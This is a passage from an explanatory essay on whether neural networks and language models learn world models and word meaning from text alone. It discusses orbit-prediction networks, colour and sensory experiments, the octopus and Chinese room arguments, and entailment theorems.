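| Context length | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force | Error on long predictions |
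|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | Lower |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | Higher |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The researchers call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context network Newtonian.

The ellipse helps with long predictions because it combines evidence from many positions. Suppose two positions, 0.2 time units apart, each have a typical error of 0.01. The velocity calculated from them will typically be off by about 0.07, or 7% of the planet's speed in the circular orbit described earlier. This error affects every later step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the error.

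Both networks trained on the same orbits to predict the next position with as little squared error as possible. Whether a network represented the ellipse or the force depended on how much of the past it could use, not on the training objective. Neither result appeared until the researchers had changed the format of the coordinates and added noise. Where the two networks differed in accuracy, the one that represented the ellipse was more accurate. So we can't assume that a network will move from Kepler's model to Newton's as its predictions improve.

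### Whether Kepler's model is a world model

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that the Keplerian network does have a world model. People can predict the flight of a ball without Newton's equations, and Liu thinks they do it by extending the curve. When a system has only one task, several world models may work equally well.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly argues that the brain of a physicist catching a ball must have some model of the ball's path, even if the physicist can't put it into symbols. But Freeborn adds that such a model lacks an advantage of Newton's laws, which use the same few principles for cannonballs and planets, so that evidence about one supports predictions about the other. A collection of separate rules could predict each case correctly without this advantage.

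The Keplerian network meets much of the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues gave in 2025. The shape and direction of the ellipse are a simplified state of the solar system, and a linear probe can read them from the network's activity. But Liu and colleagues didn't edit these values in the network's activity to see whether the predicted positions would change, so they haven't shown that the network uses them.

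For a single planet and a sun of known mass, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions also contain the same information. We can calculate the planet's ellipse and its place on that ellipse from its position and velocity, and vice versa. A network that stored orbits in Kepler's terms could therefore distinguish every state in Newton's model. It might still fail the inductive bias probe for orbits, because that test used simple functions of the Newtonian state, which can become complicated when computed from an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model that the researcher has specified, so their negative result is evidence against the network having Newton's model but doesn't rule out other models of an orbit.

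The label "Newtonian" also implies more than the experiment showed about the network with a context of two positions. All its orbits had the same value of Gm₂, and the sun never moved, so the acceleration depended only on where the planet was. The network could have learned the strength and direction of the sun's pull at each point without learning how the pull depends on mass. It might be no better than the Keplerian network at predicting an orbit around two stars. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would do better in unfamiliar situations. Researchers could test this by adding a second star or changing the mass of the first.

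### From orbits to language models

The orbit networks were trained only on positions, but text about physics also contains forces, masses and Newton's formula. A textbook might say, "The sun pulls on the Earth with a force of", followed by a number. A language model can lower its log loss by predicting that number correctly, while an orbit network gains nothing by calculating it. So text may favour Newton's model even though positions alone don't.

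*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides some evidence that varied training makes a network's internal model less arbitrary. Park trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared in the data only as code numbers. Networks that learned a single kind of question, such as finding the distance between two cities, arranged the cities internally in ways that differed quite a lot from one another. The arrangements were much more alike when each network learned two or three kinds of question, even if two networks had no kind of question in common.

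But varied training didn't guarantee that new knowledge would fit into the existing map. Park took a network that could answer all seven kinds of question and taught it about 100 invented cities. When it learned about them mainly through distances, it could use them only in distance questions. Learning through angles worked much better. Fine-tuning can therefore fail to connect new information with a good internal map, which is another reason for caution about the inductive bias probe.

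Design choices may also matter for larger systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that any network trained on tokens could have trouble learning which quantities are close together, and language models usually receive numbers as tokens. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) finds that how well larger physics models generalise depends heavily on their training data, size and architecture. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) finds that networks can learn to control simple simulated machines even when their internal models predict the machines' movements badly.

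Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor, although the models had been trained on large amounts of text about physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. The prompt also didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model able to apply Newton's law could have failed because it didn't recognise them.

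## Colours and places learned from text alone

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned from records of one small world. Ordinary text comes from people who see, hear and touch the things they write about, but a text-only model is trained only on what they write down. Colour is a good test of how much of their experience the text conveys, because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people, and the spelling of "red", "orange" and "green" doesn't show which two are most alike.

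### Eighteen colour words

CIELAB is a colour space whose three coordinates give a colour's lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with the internal activity of three language models.

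The researchers used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the positions of the samples given that name. They then ran each word through the models in 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting activity. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in words hidden from a sentence, and ELECTRA learns by spotting words that a program has replaced. Since none of the three learns by predicting the next token, the experiment shows what a network can learn from text, but not what next-token prediction in particular makes it learn.

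The 18 words form 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues ranked the pairs by how similar the model's activity was for the two words, and again by how similar the two colours look, as measured by CIELAB. They scored the match between the rankings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means the two rankings put two pairs in the same order about 62% of the time. In both, violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender, pink and orange, and its furthest included aqua, olive, black and gray. The match was modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

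A second test is weaker evidence than the ranking test that the models arrange the words themselves by colour, though its result looks impressive. A linear function of the models' activity predicted the colours of individual samples, and its score was up to 0.78 higher (on a scale where 1 is perfect) than when the colours were shuffled. But the researchers made each sample's vector by averaging the vectors of the names people had used for it. Samples that look alike usually get the same names, so the averaging adds information from human vision. Even with arbitrary vectors for the 18 names, a linear function could learn which colour goes with each name and do well on new samples.

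Much simpler methods also found some of this arrangement. Counts of which words appear near each colour word scored between 0.11 and 0.17 on the ranking test, and fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23. Larger versions of BERT generally did better than smaller ones.

Warm colours such as red and yellow matched CIELAB better than blue and green did. Abdou and colleagues suggest this reflects how people talk, because the objects people care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds are more often cool-coloured. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well, and those that describe a wide variety of things matched better. How often a word appeared in plain statements like "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference.

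### Similarity across six senses

Researchers can also ask a language model how similar two sensations are. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues did this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). For each of six kinds of sensation, they gave the models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli and three examples of human ratings, asked for ten ratings of each pair, and averaged them.

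The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sounds of musical instruments. Some of the lower figures are better than they seem because the human ratings were inconsistent. When the researchers split the human consonant ratings into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.46.

For pitch, the models' similarity ratings fell as two notes moved further apart, then rose sharply at 12 semitones, or one octave, where one note has twice the frequency of the other. Western listeners also hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. The researchers had only just collected the human pitch ratings, so the models can't have memorised them. However, their training text probably included discussion of octaves, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when asked to explain its ratings.

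The colour result needs more caution because the prompts identified colours by hex codes, whereas Abdou and colleagues' models had only the names. A hex code states how much red, green and blue light to mix. The code for pure red, #FF0000, has the maximum red and no green or blue. A model that can read these codes can compare the numbers without knowing anything about how people use the word "red".

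A second experiment did require the models to connect the codes with words. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose one of 15 names for each of 330 colour codes. Its English answers agreed with people's at 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, while two groups of English speakers agreed with each other at about 0.73. GPT-4 chose "turquoise" most often for 46 of the colours, but people did so for only 15. In Russian, which has separate everyday words for light blue and darker blue, it divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do. The codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between its English and Russian answers must come from what GPT-4 had learned about the words.

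### Feelings, senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider vocabulary of 4,442 English words, which people had rated on 18 scales in two large surveys. Seven scales measure properties that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad, or how easy that thing is to imagine. Six measure how much people experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body. The last five measure how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the torso or the legs.

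Four language models rated the same words under almost the same instructions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings therefore test what the models have learned about people's reports, not whether the models experience anything.

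The researchers compared each model with individual people, and used the agreement between one person and another as a benchmark. This table shows on how many scales there was no clear evidence that a model fell short of it:

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
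| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did not reach the benchmark on any scale for senses or movements, but they had learned something about both. According to the 2023 version, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90 for good and bad, 0.27 for vision, and 0.38 for the feet and legs. Xu and colleagues suggest that movements may be especially hard to learn about from text because people seldom describe them.

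Low ratings don't prove that the information is missing from a model. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes later work in which fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. A few thousand ratings can't replace a lifetime of tasting and walking, so part of the original gap probably came from how the models used the scales. However, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent gap between people and 21 language models when asked to list the properties of abstract concepts.

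### What images added

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on scales related to sight. Its correlation with people's average ratings was 0.76 for vision and 0.91 for how easy things are to imagine, while GPT-3.5's correlations were 0.27 and 0.26. Xu and colleagues used the human ratings to measure how closely each scale is related to vision. Across the 18 scales, the strength of that relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. The researchers conclude that training on images probably helped.

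Images can't explain all of the improvement, however. In the human data, taste ratings are almost unrelated to vision ratings, yet the gap from the human benchmark for taste fell from 2.79 standard deviations with GPT-3.5 to 0.05 with GPT-4. Gemini was also trained on images, and its gap was 5.03 standard deviations. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways, most of which OpenAI has not made public.

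Other comparisons found less benefit from images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the earlier models by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and two models trained on both text and images. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest that language may already contain so much sensory information that the two sources are hard to separate. Comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained on images would be a fairer test than comparing commercial products.

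### People born blind

People who have never seen colours also have to learn about them mainly from what others say. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many such people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which 20 blind adults could reason about the colours of unfamiliar objects from the kind of object alone, much as 19 sighted adults did.

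Brain scans also suggest that this knowledge comes from language. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reports that when people born blind thought about red, the same brain areas were active as when they thought about justice.

Blind people's knowledge of visual properties has gaps, too. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked people to match musical tones to named colours. Blind and sighted people chose similar tones for most colours, but the blind participants didn't distinguish red from green. Results for other visual properties are also mixed. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people in one study agreed that elephants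 are larger than cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

These results show that words can convey a good deal about how colours are related, but the blind people who learned this had other senses to build on. They can feel that a surface is warm or rough, so they already know what it is for an object to have a property they can sense. They can also ask questions about a shirt they are holding. A text-only model has neither advantage, so blind people's success doesn't show that words alone are enough.

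### Places, dates and word counts

Geography doesn't depend on any one sense, and text contains a lot of it. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps and timelines in language models from the LLaMA-2 and Pythia families. They ran the names of places and events through the models and fitted linear probes to the activity. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reports that the probes could read off locations and dates. Events also fell in chronological order along certain directions in a model's activity.

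A map of this kind might need very little computation. Suppose that five towns, A to E, lie at equal distances along a road from west to east. Newspapers mention two neighbouring towns together 60 times a year, towns two steps apart 40 times, and towns three steps apart 20 times. For each of the three middle towns, we can subtract the number of times it appears with A from the number of times it appears with E:

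| Town | Mentions with A | Mentions with E | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The differences put the towns in the right order and at equal distances. This calculation is a linear function of the word counts, just as a linear probe is a linear function of a network's activity.

Li and colleagues make this objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's result in their 2025 paper on world models. They point out that counts of which words occur together have long been known to contain a rough linear model of many facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. They conclude that it would take more work to show that the maps in language models count as learned in their sense.

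The objection limits what we can conclude about the networks, but it strengthens the case that text contains geography. If simple word counts are enough to draw a rough map, the way people write already reflects where places are. Similarly, word counts recovered part of the arrangement of colours that Abdou and colleagues found in BERT.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* raises the further problem that internal states might match the arrangement of places only because both match a third thing. In the example, a network that tracked which names occur together would contain a map of the road, but its predictions might depend only on the patterns of names. Researchers could test whether a model uses its map as a map by editing a town's position in the map and checking whether the model's answers about distances and directions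 change consistently.

### Swapping the colours

A model with a perfect map of how similar colours are might still lack something that sighted people know. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke imagined that violets might look to one person the way marigolds look to another. In a common modern version, called the inverted spectrum, ripe tomatoes look to someone the way grass looks to everyone else, and all the other colours are swapped in the same way.

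This person learned the word "red" from things like tomatoes, so they call tomatoes red. They also say that red is closer to orange than to blue, because their experience of orange has changed along with the rest. They say and write the same things about colour as anyone else, so no amount of text could reveal the difference. If such a person is possible, the relations among colours don't determine what any of them looks like.

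One reply, associated with the philosopher C. L. Hardin, is that colour space is too lopsided for a perfect swap. In CIELAB, for example, pure yellow on a computer screen has coordinates of about (97, −22, 94), and pure blue has (32, 79, −108). Reversing the blue–yellow coordinate everywhere would preserve all the distances, but it would move yellow to (97, −22, −94). No screen or painted surface can produce that colour, a vivid blue almost as light as white.

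We could instead leave the space alone and exchange only the names. These are the CIELAB distances between four pure screen colours:

| | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 114 | 171 | 176 |
| Yellow | | 66 | 235 |
| Green | | | 259 |

All six distances are different, so swapping any of the names changes the table. If red and green were swapped, yellow would be 66 from red instead of 114. CIELAB is less reliable for large distances than for small ones, but everyday colours show the same asymmetry. A dark blue still looks blue, while a dark yellow looks brown or olive. Someone with swapped experiences would therefore eventually describe some colours differently from everyone else.

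If this reply succeeds, a sighted person with a precise enough map of an unknown language's colour words could work out which word means yellow by comparing the map with the colours they see. A later section examines how far such matching can work without a dictionary. A text-only model has no second map to compare. The maps researchers have found are also rough. A map that agrees with CIELAB in only 62% of comparisons may not be precise enough to rule out every swap, and red and green are the colours that Saysani's blind participants failed to distinguish.

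The reply also excludes only swaps within colour space. A list of CIELAB coordinates has the same distances as the colours it describes, but the list is made of numbers. Another species could have sensations that are unlike any of ours but have the same pattern of similarities. Newman's objection, discussed later, extends this worry from colours to structure in general.

A relational map can also lack a connection between a word and the things it names, which is a separate problem from lacking an experience. A blind person may know a great deal about red without being able to pick out the red shirt in a drawer. A device that announces the colour of whatever it touches would let them find the shirt, but it wouldn't show them what red looks like. So even if no text can convey the experience of red, a system without that experience might still have a state that stands for red.

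### LeCun's case against text alone

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI, thinks text leaves out most of what a system needs to know about the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. AMI is building systems meant to learn about the physical world as children and animals do.

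LeCun supports this view with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100 terabytes and says it is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, so the child has received roughly as much data, about 115 terabytes, through sight alone. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

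The calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives seven gigabytes, but almost none of it is new. A short book about the house could contain far more facts. Blind children are a stronger objection, because they receive almost none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so LeCun could be right that people need contact with the physical world, even if the number of bytes isn't what matters.

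The results on movement support LeCun's view that some everyday knowledge rarely gets into text, but one of his more specific predictions was wrong. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models, including the text-only GPT-3.5, soon answered this question correctly. Perhaps no sentence states the general rule, but people do write about trays, carts and tablecloths, and a model can combine those descriptions.

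The broader prediction is harder to check, because the leading models of 2026 are trained on images as well as text. Their successes therefore don't show what a model can learn from text alone, and training only on text can't explain their mistakes. A fair test would need a text-only model of the same size and quality, and questions about the physical world whose answers no one has written down.

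Another reply is that LeCun's contrast between language models and world models is mistaken, because a language model is a special case of a world model. A world model in LeCun's sense predicts how the state of the world will change after an action. A language model fits this description if the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. On this view, predicting the next token and predicting video are two ends of a continuum. Between them lie predicting several tokens and predicting the network's own next internal state, as Teoh and colleagues did. Each step towards video gives up some of the advantages of text, which is plentiful and suits the transformer design.

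This reply is useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't answer LeCun's main complaint. Adding a token to a text always makes the text one token longer, so the "world" in this special case has no physics of its own. Anything the model knows about tables has to come from the token probabilities, which depend on what people have written about tables.

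## The octopus argument that form cannot yield meaning

LeCun objects that text leaves out too much about the physical world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the more basic objection that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, however much people write down.

Their thought experiment begins with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands. They find telegraphs left by earlier visitors and connected by an underwater cable, and start typing messages to each other. A highly intelligent octopus on the sea floor taps into the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at noticing statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A's messages in B's place.

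The octopus does well at small talk. One day A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, and asks how B's version works and how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it gives a reply that B often gave to similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller think all the meaning in this reply comes from A. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. They claim the octopus would then fail to pass as B.

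### The argument step by step

Bender and Koller call anything observable about language "form", including sounds and marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation, the set of pairs (e, i) where people can use the expression e to convey the communicative intent i. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and understanding e means working out i.

They also recognise a standing meaning, which an expression keeps from one use to the next. "It's cold in here" always describes the temperature, but a guest might say it to get someone to close a window. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) links this distinction to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, which separates what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it.

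The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and intents, and intents are about things outside language.
2. The training data of a text-only model contain only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a text-only model can't learn meaning.

The claim about learning from one side is too strong. Shai and colleagues' transformers received only tokens, yet a probe could read the probability of each hidden state from their activity. The experimenters, however, decided which state each probability referred to. A defender of Bender and Koller could therefore claim only that a model may learn from text how things outside language are arranged, but not which things they are. This weaker claim is much harder to refute.

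Bender and Koller accept that a machine could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend.

### The Chinese room and the stochastic parrot

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle proposed a famous precursor to the octopus argument. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

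Like the person in Searle's Chinese room, Bender and Koller's octopus handles symbols without knowing what they stand for, and the people who read its replies supply the meaning. However, Searle assumed the room's answers were perfect, whereas the octopus eventually makes a mistake. Searle also thought that connecting the room to a camera wouldn't help the person inside understand, because they would only receive more symbols. A common reply to Searle is that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even if the person doesn't. This reply has no obvious counterpart for the octopus, because the octopus learned the patterns itself.

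In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model, meaning a system that stitches word sequences together according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that on any plausible reading, the slogan doesn't imply a fundamental limit on thinking or grounding. The Othello experiments also count against this description, because Othello-GPT could predict moves for edited boards that no legal game can reach.

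### Whether the octopus would fail

Bender and Koller make one claim about behaviour and another about meaning. The first is that the octopus would give itself away when A needed help with a new problem. They gave GPT-2 the message about the bear and report in an appendix that its replies were no help.

Current models handle such requests well. They can design a catapult from sticks and rope, suggest improvements, and find mistakes in someone else's instructions. The leading models have also trained on images, so they aren't in the octopus's position. But earlier text-only models could already do much more than reply "Cool idea, great job!" GPT-3.5 could answer LeCun's question about pushing a table. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) reports that the largest models of the time could write coherent stories and solve complex problems involving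 quantities.

The octopus may fail because it has read only two people's small talk, while a language model has read engineering manuals. If so, the cause is too little text, not a lack of grounding. Bender and Koller also claim only that the octopus's replies will eventually differ from a person's. They set no limit on how long that might take, so no success by a language model could prove them wrong.

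They also mention the test of picking out a coconut from a row of objects. A text-only model can't do this because it can't see the objects. If someone described each one in writing, however, it could easily choose the brown, hairy one with three dark spots at one end. Its failure with the real objects therefore doesn't show that it lacks information about coconuts.

The claim about meaning doesn't depend on any of this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. This argument would apply even if the model designed a perfect catapult. But it covers only the words a model produces. A state inside the model might still stand for coconuts, much as the current in a smoke detector is connected to smoke even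 though the detector has no intentions.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that language models may have intentions in two senses. They say that a model's words come from internal representations of meaning, and that the model probably does some simple planning about what a sentence will achieve. The first claim assumes that the internal states already have meaning, which is the point in dispute.

### Meaning as conceptual role

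Piantadosi and Hill's main reply is that meaning depends much less on reference, the connection between words and objects, than the octopus argument assumes. They argue that a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, which is its place in a network of inferences and relations to other concepts.

They note that we understand "justice" although there is no object to point to, and that we can reason about the king of San Francisco although there isn't one. We could also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house. Something is a stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. In physics, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each one separately. Many people use the equation but can't say much about what its terms ultimately refer to.

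These examples show that there is more to meaning than reference, but not that a system could do without reference altogether. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", another of the examples, even though no such thing exists, because we know about aphids and accordions, which do exist. The examples also do little to undermine Bender and Koller's own definition, which is about intents. Someone who calls a decision unjust is trying to communicate something, whether or not "justice" names an object.

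Piantadosi and Hill include reference in meaning as one part of a conceptual role, important for some concepts and not for others. They accept that the octopus is missing parts of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. They compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O, whose concept of water is incomplete but not meaningless. The comparison is only partly fair, because people could drink water and point to it long before they knew any chemistry, so their concept grew while it was already connected to water.

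The most useful part of the reply explains how text could reveal conceptual roles. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can infer those concepts from the writing, just as astronomers inferred a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill also cite work from 1980 showing that measurements of one changing quantity can sometimes reveal the geometry of a system with several. That is a good precedent for recovering structure from limited data. But a swinging weight and an electrical circuit can have the same geometry, and the reconstruction wouldn't show which of them produced the measurements.

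In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations such as one sentence following from another, from referential semantics. Søgaard's case for reference relies on matching structures, which a later section examines. There are mathematical results about the inferential semantics that text contains.

### Finding entailment in text

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that an optimal predictor's probabilities would reveal whether one sentence entails another, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote the text.

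Their simplest case assumes that speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). In other words, after saying x, speakers are as likely to say y as to repeat x.

Suppose that John has no cats, one cat or two cats, with equal probability. There are only three possible sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" (meaning at least one) and "John has two cats". Everyone knows how many cats John has and says two sentences. If John has two cats, two of the sentences are true, so each pair of them has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If John has one cat, speakers can only say "John has a cat" twice. Averaging over the three situations gives these probabilities:

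| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | John has two cats | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| John has two cats | John has a cat | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| John has a cat | John has a cat | 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12 |
| John has a cat | John has two cats | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so having two cats entails having a cat, but the last two differ, so the reverse doesn't hold. A predictor could learn this without any information about cats, since the probabilities would stay the same if we replaced "cat" with "boat" in every sentence.

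Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem concerns speakers who try to give a listener as much information as possible in as few words as possible, following principles that Grice proposed. For them, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If x entails y, then adding y tells the listener nothing new, just like repeating y.

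The test is hard to use in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences by counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Testing ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never read, but low log loss doesn't guarantee that these estimates are accurate. People rarely say the same sentence twice in a row, so a model can be badly wrong about p(yy) with almost no effect on its loss.

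Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, the test detected entailment well above chance, and better models generally gave better results. But it worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted, because the models gave entailed sentences relatively high probabilities instead of relatively low ones.

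The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Under the theory's assumptions, the figure should be well below 0.01%. Many of these sentences were repetitions, and others were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer complained about finding a lemon in a beer, then stressed that it was a lemon and not an orange.

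For sentences that differed in their use of "and" or "or", the original direction worked better. Researchers therefore need examples labelled by people to know which way to read the test, so it has some of the limitations of a probe. Merrill and colleagues also report an error in the original theorem, which can classify a near-contradiction as an entailment. The experiment is still evidence that models learn something about which sentences follow from which by predicting ordinary text.

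### What assertions leave undetermined

Bender and Koller also applied their argument to programming languages. They claimed that a system trained only on code couldn't learn what the code does when it runs. One reply is that programmers often include tests in their code. The line "assert x == 3" after "x = 3" shows a reader that x now equals 3.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could learn from such assertions. The learner can choose any two expressions and a context, and ask whether the expressions have the same value there. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a representation of each expression. Another program must then decide from these representations, without asking further questions, whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

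If each expression's value never changes, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. In ordinary arithmetic, 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 both match "8" first, so they get the same representation. This representation captures that they are equal, but does not connect either expression to eight coconuts.

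The learner can fail if an expression's value depends on the context. Suppose a program checks whether a number n is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. The learner asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 500, and the answer is "true" each time. Both M = 501 and M = ∞ fit these answers, but the check for n = 501 is false if M = 501 and true if M = ∞. No matter how many "true" answers the learner gets, some finite M will fit them as well as M = ∞ does.

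This proves that assertions can leave meaning undetermined, but the standard is very strict. The learner must be right about infinitely many cases, and it must finish asking questions before it knows which case it will face. If n can't exceed 1,000, ten well-chosen questions are enough. Grounding wouldn't obviously help, since someone who ran the program a finite number of times would have the same problem. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

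### Barenholtz and language without the world

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz agrees with Bender and Koller that text-only models lack grounding, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), he imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and someone discovers an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. He thinks language is like these tablets. A language model has only the relations between "red" and other words, such as "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", yet it can produce language. He concludes that language must contain everything needed to continue itself, and that it works this way in people too. On this view, the purpose of language is to produce more language, mental images and coordinated action, not to describe the world. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion 1 with Elan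 Barenholtz*, he adds that language "doesn't need a world model".

The strongest objection is that language has this predictable structure because people who deal with the world produced it. Babylonian astronomers recorded lunar eclipses on clay tablets, and eclipses repeat in a cycle of about 18 years. An algorithm could predict later entries from earlier ones without any information about the moon, but the entries follow that pattern only because the moon does. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* points out that language models rely on texts "produced by grounded human heads". Text also changes when the world does, so no one could have predicted from patterns in the text of 2018 that people would soon be writing about lockdowns.

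A language model's success shows that a system can continue text without its own contact with the world, but not that language would have the same structure if nobody had such contact.

The claim about world models needs a separate answer. In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, Barenholtz discusses the board researchers found in Othello-GPT and the maps they found in language models. He argues that if the senses provide enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use it to guide behaviour without first building a model.

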